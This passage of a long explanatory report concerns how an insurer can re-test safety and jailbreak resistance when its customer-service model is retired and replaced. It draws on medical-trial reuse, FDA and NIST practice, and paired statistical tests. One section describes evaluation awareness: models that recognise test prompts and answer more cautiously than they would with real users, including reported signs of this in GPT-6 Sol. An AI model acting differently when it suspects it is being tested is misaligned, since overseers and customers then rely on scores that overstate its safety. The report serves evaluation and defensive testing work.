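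The AI Office doesn't appear to have issued detailed public guidance on Appendix 2 either. It met the signatories on July 17, 2026, two weeks before enforcement began, to discuss how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the safety discussion covered two other subjects, including how developers can learn about risks by studying the use of their models after release. This monitoring is especially relevant to a similarly safe or safer model, because outsiders may have done little testing of it.

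The other subject was "marginal-risk" clauses, which some developers include in their safety policies. These clauses let a developer consider going further with its own models if a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said developers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Appendix 2 also lets a developer justify a model by comparing it with another, but not if the developer has reason to consider the other model unacceptably risky.

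The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. It could then set a figure for what counts as a negligible margin of error and require matched jailbreak tests for any model whose safety depends on its refusals.

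## Medical AI: reusing trial data where the old and new model agree

The EU's rule compares two models by their total benchmark scores. In *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose comparing medical AI models patient by patient. Their trial design, BRIDGE, reuses a patient's data from an earlier trial only if the old and new models make the same prediction for that patient. This gives a clearer justification for reusing data than a vendor's equivalence claim does, because it specifies which data carry over and why.

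The design is for risk models, which sort patients into high and low risk. A hospital might use one to decide which women should have an MRI scan as well as a mammogram. An accurate model doesn't necessarily improve patients' health, so researchers measure its effect in a randomised trial, which assigns the extra scan at random. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the developer may have a new version ready before the trial ends.

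### How the design works

Suppose a completed trial enrolled women whom an old model had flagged as high-risk, and randomly assigned some of them to get an MRI scan. The researchers run the new model on the stored mammograms. They reuse a woman's data in the new trial if both models flag her, and exclude her data if only the old model does. The old trial contains no women whom only the new model flags, so the researchers have to enrol them.

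The effect of the scan on the new model's high-risk patients is a weighted average,

Δ = c · E₁ + (1 − c) · E₂,

where c is the share of those patients whom the old model also flags, E₁ is the effect on patients flagged by both models, and E₂ is the effect on patients flagged only by the new one. The old trial provides evidence about E₁, and the new enrolment provides evidence about E₂.

This depends on an assumption called exchangeability. If the two models f and f′ make the same prediction for a patient with characteristics x, then

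E_old[Y(f(x)) | x] = E_new[Y(f′(x)) | x],

where Y is the patient's outcome and E the average in each trial. In other words, similar patients with the same prediction would do equally well on average in either trial, whichever model made the prediction. This is plausible because the model affects a patient only through the decision to scan her, and the scan is the same whichever model recommended it.

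Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for judging whether the assumption holds. The two trials should recruit similar patients, offer the same intervention and measure outcomes in the same way, and clinicians in both should follow the model's recommendations. Changes in medical practice can make the assumption false even if the models agree. For example, if more high-risk women now take tamoxifen, which lowers the risk of breast cancer, the old trial's data will overstate how many would develop the disease today. Reuse can also carry over a bias from the old trial, such as having too few patients from ethnic minorities.

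### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose a trial of either model needs 1,000 high-risk patients, with the same split between scanned and unscanned. The number of new patients required is

N′ = N · [(1 − c) + max(0, c − d)],

where N is 1,000, c is as before, and d is the share of the old model's high-risk patients whom the new model also flags. If both models flag equally many people, c equals d. With 60% agreement, the researchers can reuse 600 patients' data and enrol 400 new patients.

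Suppose the scan prevents three advanced cancers per 100 women flagged by both models, but only one per 100 flagged by the new model alone. The overall effect among women the new model flags is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 per 100. If the old trial had found three per 100, applying that figure to the new model would have overstated the benefit by more than a third.

The saving is smaller if the old model flagged many more people than the new one. Suppose it flagged twice as many, so that c is 90% and d is 45%. The new trial needs 900 patients flagged by both models, but the old trial contains only 450. The researchers must enrol the other 450 and the 100 whom only the new model flags, or 550 in total.

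### How often the models agreed

Nercessian and colleagues measured agreement between models on mammograms, electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and intensive-care records used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each model flagged the 5% of cases it rated most at risk.

| Data | Old and new model | Main difference | New model's high-risk cases also flagged by the old one |
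|---|---|---|---|
| 130,712 mammograms | ImgOnly DL, Mirai | Design | 46.6% |
| 130,712 mammograms | AI-Density, Mirai | What the model predicts | 2.5% |
| 22,400 ECGs | ResNet, S4-ECG | Design | 49.6% |
| 22,400 ECGs | SEER, S4-ECG | Training data and what the model predicts | 14.2% |
| 1.28 million hourly records | GRU-Dynamic, GRU-Full | Input data | 64.8% |
| 1.28 million hourly records | LSTM-Full, GRU-Full | Design | 52.3% |

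AI-Density and Mirai agreed on fewer of these cases than the roughly 5% expected by chance for two unrelated models, even though the same team built both from the same dataset. AI-Density predicts how dense a radiologist would judge the breast to be, whereas Mirai predicts cancer. A shared developer and shared data are therefore weak evidence of how much of an old trial can be reused. Even the pairs that predicted the same thing disagreed on between a third and just over half of the new model's high-risk cases.

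The researchers then simulated a trial of Mirai that followed a completed trial of ImgOnly DL. They assumed a cancer rate of 2% among high-risk women and a 30% reduction from MRI. A trial from scratch would need 20,392 women. Reuse would supply 9,503 of them, including 1,901 who had been scanned, and save about $2.85 million at $1,500 per scan. If the old trial were half finished, reuse would save about half as much. The simulation doesn't show that its assumptions would hold in a real trial.

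### When the same prediction has a different effect

The assumption that clinicians follow the model is open to doubt. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) points out that clinicians' trust in a model depends on how well it performs. A nurse who has seen a model raise many false sepsis alarms may ignore an alarm that she would have acted on if it came from a better model. The patient's outcome could then depend on which model is in use, even though both would raise the alarm.

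Chen and Oberst allow for this by calculating a range for the new model's effect. They assume that, for the same output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome, and that when a model raises no alarm, clinicians act as they would without a model. If the original trial included two models, researchers can check both assumptions by comparing outcomes for patients who got the same output from each. Chen and Oberst therefore see a benefit in testing more than one model in a trial.

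The old data may not include some of the new model's outputs. For example, if the old model raised an alarm at risk scores above 80 and the new one does so above 70, nobody in the old trial with a score between 70 and 80 received an alarm. If 10% of patients have such scores, and nothing is known about how an alarm would affect their survival, the range of possible overall survival rates under the new model must be at least ten percentage points wide.

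### Why the method doesn't work for a chat assistant

The insurer could use similar reasoning for a model that only marks claims "investigate" or "pay". Suppose its investigators have spent months finding out which of the old model's flagged claims were fraudulent. If the new model flags one of those claims, the insurer can reuse the investigators' finding. They need to investigate only the claims that the new model flags and the old model didn't.

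A chat assistant's answers are much harder to match. Two replies to a claimant may differ only in the deadline they give, and someone has to judge the new answer to decide whether that difference matters. The assistant may also answer the same question differently the next time, so one matching pair doesn't establish that the models agree.

Reusing results would also save less in a jailbreak test. BRIDGE saves money because running a model on stored mammograms costs far less than following patients for three years. In a jailbreak test, the insurer can find out whether the new model agrees with the old one only by sending the new model the attack and reading its response, which is the test the insurer hoped to skip. At most, the insurer avoids grading a response identical to the old one.

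A mammogram stays the same whichever model reads it, but in a conversation like those the insurer stored, a different reply can change what the customer writes next. The same problem arises when an agent changes a file or an account, because the agent then has to work with the changed version.

Attackers create a further problem because they choose their inputs to suit the model. Suppose the old model refused all 1,000 prompts in a set of attacks and the new one refuses 990. The models agree on 99% of the prompts, so the other ten make up only 1% of the weight in an average like the one BRIDGE uses. An attacker who finds those ten can send only those, which raises their weight to 100%.

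### Agreeing on changes and tests in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has another way to avoid a full review of every new version. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says that a plan should contain:

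- a description of each planned change, such as retraining the model on new data of the same type
- a protocol for making and testing each change, with the pass criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together

The FDA reissued this guidance as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), with the same three parts. The guidance is advice to manufacturers, though the plans themselves have a basis in law.

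A manufacturer must not release a change that fails its test unless it can resolve the failure. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. The comparison with the original stops small changes from adding up unnoticed, as Anthropic's 2025 rule did.

Under such a plan, the FDA's permission carries over to the new version, but the manufacturer still has to test it. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to verify. A promise to improve a model's personality, like the one behind the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, would be too vague. An insurer with enough bargaining power could write a similar plan into its contract, listing the changes the vendor may make and the tests each new version must pass.

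### Why a reused test set becomes unreliable

The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that testing every version on the same test set can make later versions look better than they are. Developers keep the changes that raise the score, and some of those changes help only with the cases in that set. This is called overfitting to the test set.

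Suppose a developer tries ten versions on a test of 200 questions, and each version would answer 70% correctly in the long run. Chance moves each score up or down by about 3.2 points. If the ten results are independent, the best version will score about 75% on average, although it is no better than the others. Similar versions tend to make the same mistakes, so the best score would usually be less inflated than this.

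In an experiment that the FDA describes, researchers repeatedly retrained five kinds of model and tested them on the same small dataset. Measured performance rose well above true performance. Thresholdout, a method that controls access to the test data, reduced the error but made the results less certain.

In *BRIDGE*, a single-author preprint about a different method with the same name, Sunaryono (2026) measured how often this kind of selection misleads developers. Across five collections of prediction tasks, if a developer had accepted every update that scored better on the data used to choose it, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates would have been no better, or worse, on fresh data. For apparent gains of half a point or less, the share was between 38% and 64%. Sunaryono's method, which uses separate data to choose and judge each update and requires clear evidence of a gain,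 cut the share to 1.7% or less. The study didn't cover chat models.

The same thing can happen to the insurer if it keeps rewording its prompt until the replacement passes the old tests, or gives those tests to the vendor to train on. The insurer therefore needs some fresh cases for its regression test.

### A regulator's finding of equivalence

"Equivalent" also has a formal meaning in US device regulation. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer compares its device with a predicate, an earlier device already legally on the market. The FDA then decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent". To qualify, it must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

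If the predicate has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare its device with the predicate as the FDA authorised it, before any changes made under the plan. A changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later application. Devices can still drift over a series of clearances, but the FDA reviews the device each time. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may face legal action, including seizure of the device.

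Substantial equivalence requires a named predecessor, a defined use and evidence that a regulator can reject, though the two devices don't have to behave identically. The account manager's assurance to the insurer specifies no use, and nobody independent has reviewed it.

### Borrowing results from a similar system

Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024) go further in *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, a white paper published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They propose reusing test results from a different AI system when tests would be too dangerous, expensive or difficult to run on the real one. For example, a developer might test a self-driving car's obstacle avoidance on a robot vacuum cleaner that uses similar software.

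The developer first looks for a stand-in, or proxy, that resembles the real system in five respects. It then tests both systems in normal use to check the resemblance. Finally, it runs misuse cases, such as a failed sensor or a hacked algorithm, on the proxy. If the insurer treated its old model as a proxy for the replacement, it could check only some of the five similarities.

| Required similarity | Could the insurer establish it? |
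|---|---|
| Operating environment | Yes, if the rest of its system stays the same |
| Purpose | Yes |
| Operational characteristics, including the harm a failure could cause | Partly, because it would have to test how the new model behaves |
| Algorithms and training data | Only if the vendor discloses them |
| Development techniques | Only if the vendor discloses them |

The white paper concedes that matching the training data "may be impossible to achieve". It also reports no experiment showing that a proxy's results predict the real system's. In its worked example, the robot vacuum cleaner gets the same maximum score for risk to people as the self-driving car, which suggests the ratings need more work. Laplante and colleagues describe the idea as a suggestion and say it would be a significant research advance if it worked.

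Even a close match in normal use would not justify reusing the insurer's jailbreak results. Chang and colleagues found that models trained from the same recipe could refuse about equally often and still have different weaknesses. The insurer also needs a proxy less than the developer of a self-driving car does, because it can send jailbreak prompts to the replacement model in a test environment without endangering anyone.

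## Replacing a retired model: a regression test worked through with numbers

The insurer can test a replacement model at any time, but it can compare it with the old one only while the vendor still runs both. Suppose the insurer's customer-service assistant runs on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists January 22, 2027 as that model's retirement date and recommends Claude Opus 5.5 as its replacement. The date is real, but the insurer is hypothetical, and its test results are invented and don't describe either model's actual performance.

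### How long both models are available

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic gave customers 60 days' notice of the retirement, the minimum it promises. Opus 5.5 had been available since September, so an insurer that didn't wait for the notice could have run the old and new models side by side for about four months.

OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, its usual minimum for generally available models, but only three months for GPT-4.1.

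Many developers replace a retired model only after its shutdown, when they can no longer run it to compare it with the new one. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied code changes in open-source projects that had used retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the moves to another model came after the shutdown date. The figure was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on these changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, though some developers may have tested without saying so, and an insurer is probably more careful than a hobby project.

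Requests to Opus 4.5 will fail after January 22. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but customers can't use them. The insurer should therefore save the old model's full responses by January 22, along with the prompts, settings, tool results and dates.

The insurer needs to keep the responses as well as the pass or fail labels, because it may later want to score the responses differently. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested how well OpenAI models follow exact instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did 3.9 points worse than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points worse under scoring that allowed small differences in format. They could make both comparisons because they had kept the responses, which they published so that others could rescore them.

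The insurer should also keep its tests outside the vendor's tools. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, where customers could store and run tests, to shut down on November 30, 2026, along with its service for storing reusable prompts.

### What to keep the same

A comparison shows the effect of changing the model only if little else changes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by an average of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 points in version 0.5. The paper cautions that the smaller increase is not direct evidence of safer models, because the two versions used different models, prompts, attacks and judges. The insurer would have the same problem if it compared last year's report on Opus 4.5 with a new test of Opus 5.5.

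A judge model can make more mistakes on one set of responses than on another. When Maple and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses in the main test, but it flagged only 18.65% of the responses to jailbreaks, so its false alarms must have been much rarer there.

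The insurer therefore has to check its judge on responses from both of its own models. If about 20 of 2,000 responses are harmful, a false-alarm rate of 2% would add about 40 false failures. In this example, staff read every response the judge flags and a random sample of the rest.

Opus 4.5 lets customers lower the temperature, which controls randomness, but Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any value other than the default. If the insurer ran its old tests at a temperature of zero, it needs to collect a new baseline from Opus 4.5 at the default setting before January 22.

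The system prompt raises a different problem, because instructions written for one model may not suit another. Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, describe a process at IBM Japan in which developers reuse their test cases after changing a chatbot's model but have to rework its prompts. They expect this to take as much effort as writing prompts for a new application. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) adds that developers should ideally avoid judging a new model with a prompt that doesn't suit it. Three runs separate the two effects:

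| Model | System prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Old | Baseline |
| Opus 5.5 | Old | Shows the effect of changing only the model |
| Opus 5.5 | Adapted | Tests the assistant the insurer would release |

If the insurer adapts the prompt, it needs some new test cases, since repeated tuning can fit the prompt to the old ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the insurer keeps the old system prompt because it works well enough on Opus 5.5.

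An assistant may also call the model several times for one question. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a system that makes separate calls to check safety, classify the request, reword it, write an answer and format it, and recommends retesting each call when the model changes. If each of the five steps worked 99% of the time, and failures were independent, the whole chain would work about 95% of the time.

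Finally, the insurer should send each prompt to both models at about the same time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of Claude models in which a database function written with Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. This could have been chance or a change in the service. If the insurer tests one model in November and the other in January, it may mistake such a change for a difference between the models.

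### Sixteen new failures and twelve fixed ones

The insurer sends 2,000 adversarial prompts to both versions. The old model gives a harmful response to 20 of them, and the new one to 24.

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 1,964 | 16 |
| Old model fails | 12 | 8 |

The new model fixed 12 failures and introduced 16 negative flips. The insurer can use McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the difference. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts this test for comparing an original language model with an altered version.

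The test ignores the 1,972 prompts on which the models had the same result. If the two models were equally likely to fail, each of the 28 changed results would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 12 is

p = 2 · P(X ≥ 16) ≈ 0.57,

where X is the number of heads in 28 tosses. Kübler and colleagues recommend counting only splits in which the new model does worse, which gives about 0.29. Neither figure is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test finds no significant difference.

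The test could easily have missed a real decline, so this result does not confirm that the models are equivalent. Even a split of 19 to 9, which would mean that the failure rate had risen by half a percentage point, would not be significant under the two-sided test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that two systems are equivalent or that the test was too small.

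### How much worse the new model could be

A non-inferiority test is more useful to the insurer. It assumes that the new model is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes how to apply it to two models tested on the same data. The insurer first chooses a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest drop in performance it would accept.

The margin should reflect the harm that extra failures would do. Suppose that each month attackers send the assistant about 1,000 messages, and the insurer's reviewers could catch and correct five more harmful replies. That gives a margin of five in 1,000, or 0.5 percentage points. The insurer has to choose the margin before seeing any results, because otherwise it could pick one that the new model already meets.

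Let b be the number of negative flips, c the number of fixed failures and n the number of prompts. The measured worsening is

d = (b − c) / n = (16 − 12) / 2,000 = 0.2 percentage points.

Its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the result, is

SE = √{[(b + c)/n − d²] / n} ≈ 0.26 points.

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the worsening is then

d + 1.645 · SE ≈ 0.64 points.

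This is above 0.5, so the new model has not met the margin. If the insurer had ignored the pairing and treated the two failure rates as independent, the bound would have been about 0.74 points.

Missing the margin doesn't prove that the new model is too dangerous. *Stateful CARS* (2026) reports an agent study of 15 tasks in which four of six comparisons missed their margin only because the uncertainty was too large. The insurer's result is similar, because its best estimate is that the new model is 0.2 points worse, which it could accept.

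More prompts would reduce the uncertainty. If the failure rates stayed the same and m is the margin, the upper bound would fall to 0.5 points with

n = 1.645² · [(b + c)/2,000 − d²] / (m − d)² ≈ 4,200 prompts.

But even if these rates were the true ones, the result would exceed the margin by chance about half the time. To have an 80% chance of meeting the margin, the insurer would need about 9,600 prompts, calculated by replacing 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842. If the models were equally likely to fail, and results changed as often as in the first test, about 3,500 prompts would be enough.

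The insurer should set the new total in advance. If it kept adding prompts and stopped as soon as the bound dropped below 0.5, it would be more likely to approve a model that was too weak.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing cases whose results are unlikely to change, since these add no statistical power. They cut one knowledge test almost in half while keeping most of the cases whose results changed. This is risky for an adversarial test, because every negative flip comes from a prompt that the old model passed. If the insurer dropped the prompts that Opus 4.5 always refused, it could miss the ones that the replacement fails to refuse.

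### Repeated runs and related prompts

These calculations treat each prompt as an independent trial with one result, but a model can answer the same prompt differently on another run. Xu and Wu dealt with this by sending 900 questions 50 times each to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant.

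| Update | Test | Change in average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 points | 10.8% | 4.8% |

When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes, so chance is a poor explanation for these figures. They also cite an earlier study of small models in which running each item only once missed 42% of the reliable changes. None of these tests concerned jailbreaks, and Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' results varied.

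The insurer can't afford to run every prompt 50 times, but it could run the 36 prompts that either model failed another 20 times on both models. If the old model fails a prompt eight times in 20 and the new one fails it nine times, the new model probably doesn't have a new weakness there, even if the first run looked like a negative flip. If the old model never fails the prompt and the new one fails it 15 times, the weakness is almost certainly new. These extra runs help staff understand the flips, but they shouldn't replace the original count, because some of the 1,964 prompts that both models passed would also fail on another try.

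Running all 2,000 prompts a second time on the old model is useful too. If Opus 4.5's two runs differ on 20 prompts, most of the 28 changes between versions could be ordinary variation.

Related prompts make the sample less informative than it looks. Suppose the insurer's 2,000 prompts are really 100 harmful requests, each in 20 wordings. If a new model becomes weaker on one request, many of its wordings may fail together. For groups of m prompts, the variance grows by a factor of about

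1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the changes within a group. With 20 wordings and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The 2,000 prompts would then be worth about 1,000 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.64 to about 0.81 points. *Stateful CARS* handles this problem by treating all the runs of one task as a single unit.

The upper bound also depends on what the prompts represent. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, which is harder to estimate. The insurer's figure of 0.64 points applies to the wider range only if its 2,000 prompts are a fair sample of that range. The figure may not apply to an attacker's prompts, because an attacker has no reason to choose from the same range.

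Staff should read all 16 negative flips regardless of the statistical result, because a single flip can matter far more than the total. For example, 15 might be rude jokes while one reveals another customer's medical record.

### What a test with no failures shows

If neither model revealed another customer's data in response to any of the 2,000 prompts, McNemar's test is uninformative because no results changed. The insurer can instead calculate the highest failure rate consistent with seeing no failures on these prompts.

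If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This approximation is called the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At a leak rate of 0.15%, the 1,000 hostile messages a month would cause an average of 1.5 leaks. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one message in 10,000 causes a leak, the insurer would need about 30,000 trials without a leak.

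The calculation assumes that future messages resemble the test prompts. It doesn't limit what a determined attacker can achieve with a new method.

### Searching for new attacks

Replaying old prompts biases the results because people usually found those prompts by attacking the old model. As a rule, the MLCommons benchmark doesn't test any model used to create its attacks, because its designers reason that the model would be at an unfair disadvantage. The old model has that disadvantage in the insurer's test, so the replacement tends to look safer than it is.

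The bias can also favor the old model. If the insurer has spent a year changing its system prompt to block known attacks on Opus 4.5, the old model will look strong against those attacks, and the new one may not.

The insurer can fix this by searching for attacks on both models from scratch, with the same budget for each. It might give each model 40 hours of human testing and 20,000 automated attempts, using the same starting requests and judge. Half the testers should begin with the old model and half with the new one, because they will learn from the first model they attack. The attacker model also has to stay the same, which it didn't in Franco's comparison of Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

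The insurer then tries every successful attack on both models. Suppose it gets these results:

| Attacks found on | Number that work on the old model | Number that work on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 6 |
| New model | 7 | 15 |

Equally extensive searches found ten attacks on the old model and 15 on the new one, eight of which don't work on the old model. If the insurer had only replayed the old model's ten attacks, it would have seen six succeed and concluded that the new model was safer. The difference between ten and 15 could be chance, so it doesn't prove that the new model is weaker overall, but the eight new attacks expose real weaknesses that the insurer has to deal with before release.

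A shorter search that finds no working attacks on the new model doesn't show that it is as strong as an old model that withstood 40 hours. If testers find working attacks at a steady average rate, T hours without a success are consistent with a rate of up to about 3/T successes an hour. After 40 hours without a success, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 13 hours. After four hours, it could be as high as about three every four hours.

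The search should cover many attack methods, not only the one that worked best before, because Chang and colleagues found that the best attack often differed even between models trained from the same recipe.

MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret so that developers can't train their models against them. An insurer is right to report a serious jailbreak to its vendor, but it should then replace that prompt in its own test, because the vendor could train against it.

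### When a model recognises a test

Two models can get equal scores and still behave differently with real users if one is better at recognising tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that treats an artificial prompt as a test may answer it more cautiously than it would answer the same request from a customer.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test prompts and never fails on those. If it fails on a share f of the others, its measured failure rate is

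F = (1 − r) · f.

If both of the insurer's models have a measured rate of 1%, a paired test would show no difference between them. But if only the new model recognises tests, and does so 40% of the time, its rate on unrecognised prompts is 1% / 0.6, or about 1.7%.

Evidence from 2026 shows that the problem exists, but not that it is always this large. GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test more often in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks than in the original work, but leaving those tasks out barely changed OpenAI's main result. A model could also recognise a test without writing that down.

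Maple and colleagues found that three of the eight models they tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests in plain words. The models may have refused because they recognised the form of a jailbreak. The researchers also consider it possible that the models misunderstood the disguised requests or that the judge misread the answers. If recognition is the cause, those models could be less safe against a jailbreak that looks like an ordinary message.

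The insurer can check for this by writing each harmful request in two ways, once as an obvious test prompt and once inside a realistic conversation based on its stored ones. If the new model does much better on the obvious version than on the realistic one, and the old model doesn't, the equal scores are misleading and the realistic version gives the better estimate. This check can't catch a model that recognises both versions as tests.

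### What to ask the vendor

The vendor can answer some questions that no customer test can. The insurer should ask Anthropic:

- Did you change the pre-training, the post-training or only the software that runs the model, and did the safety training data change?
- Which exact versions did you compare, on which tests, and how many cases went from pass to fail?
- What worsening would you have accepted, and did you decide that before testing?
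- Did your testers search for new attacks on this model, and how much time did they spend on each version?
- Which filters run outside the model, and will you tell us before you change them?
- How often did the new model show signs of recognising a test?

A vendor may have good reasons not to publish its attack prompts, but it could still report the number of negative flips in each category. If it gives only overall scores, the insurer should plan its own tests as if it knew nothing about the flips in each category.

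The insurer could also ask for more time. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. Amazon Bedrock and the Claude service that Google runs on its cloud set their own retirement dates, so Opus 4.5 may stay available there for longer. If the insurer switched to one of these services, it would have to check that the results are the same.

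### Releasing the new model in stages

The test results may justify a small release before they justify a full one. The insurer could plan its 60 days like this:

| Dates | Work |
|---|---|
| November 23 to December 4 | Set the margin and attack budget, and save the old model's responses |
| December 7 to 18 | Replay the prompts and search for attacks on both models |
| December 21 to January 1 | Fix problems and test again with fresh cases |
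| January 4 to 15 | Send 5% of conversations to the new model, then 50% |
| January 18 to 21 | Send all conversations to the new model |
| January 22 | Anthropic retires Opus 4.5 |

At 200 conversations a day, the new model would handle 50 in the first working week of release and 500 in the second. If none of the 550 went wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, by the rule of three. A staged release can therefore catch common problems, such as a broken format, but it provides little evidence about rare failures and may not attract any serious attackers.

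Before the release, the insurer could also run the new model on copies of live conversations without showing customers its replies. This protects customers and produces more cases, but someone has to check the replies.

The insurer should decide in advance what would make it switch back. One confirmed leak of a customer's data might be enough, whereas a few badly formatted replies might not. Switching back also has to be quick. In 94% of the migrations that Kim studied, the developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into it. The insurer should keep the model's name, system prompt and filters together in its settings so that staff can change them all at once.

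From January 22, the insurer can no longer return to Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's own service. It needs another fallback, such as passing conversations to staff or using a third model that it has already tested. Opus 4.6 is the next version after Opus 4.5, but Anthropic may retire it as early as February 5, 2027. The earliest retirement date for Opus 5 is July 24, so Opus 5 is a more useful fallback.

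### What carries over to the new model

The insurer can reuse its test cases and scoring rules, because these describe what the assistant should do, whichever model runs it. Some of its safety controls also carry over. For example, if the assistant's database account can open only the logged-in customer's file, no jailbreak can make the model use that account to open someone else's.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) has separate tests for the guardrails, the steps that call the model, and the surrounding application. This helps show which controls depend on the model. A filter that blocks account numbers by their format works the same way as before. A filter that uses Opus 4.5 to check whether a reply is safe will itself need a replacement, and one built around the old model's wording may miss the new model's mistakes.

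The insurer can reuse other results once a paired sample supports them. For ordinary questions about policies, for example, it could run a few hundred representative cases on both models. If the new model meets the margin and staff find no serious negative flips, the larger set of old results remains useful. For adversarial tests, a sample of old prompts isn't enough because an attacker can choose different ones.

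Tests of agents, which take actions such as changing a claim, also need a full rerun because one different action can change the rest of the task. Agent tests with few tasks are unreliable. In *Stateful CARS*, the average score rose by 0.133 in one comparison and fell by 0.133 in another, although both used the same Claude Haiku configuration on 15 tasks.

| Old test or control | Can the insurer reuse it? | What it needs to check |
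|---|---|---|
| Test cases, scoring rules and margins | Yes | That they still fit the assistant's purpose |
| Database permissions, payment limits and fixed-format filters | Yes | That they don't call the old model and that nobody has changed them |
| Old jailbreaks | Yes, as prompts to try first | Whether they work on the new model |
| Accuracy on ordinary questions | After a paired sample | The upper bound on the worsening, and each serious negative flip |
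| Format, tone and refusals of ordinary requests | After a paired sample | Each property separately, with the system prompt it will release |
| The judge's measured accuracy | After a paired sample | Human labels for responses from both models |
| Adversarial test results | No, rerun | Old attacks, plus a new search with an equal budget |
| Clean results for rare, severe failures | No, rerun | Whether the number of trials is large enough under the rule of three |
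| Results for agents that use tools | No, rerun | Complete tasks in a test environment |
| Filters that use the old model or depend on its wording | No, rebuild or retest | Failures that the new model actually produces |
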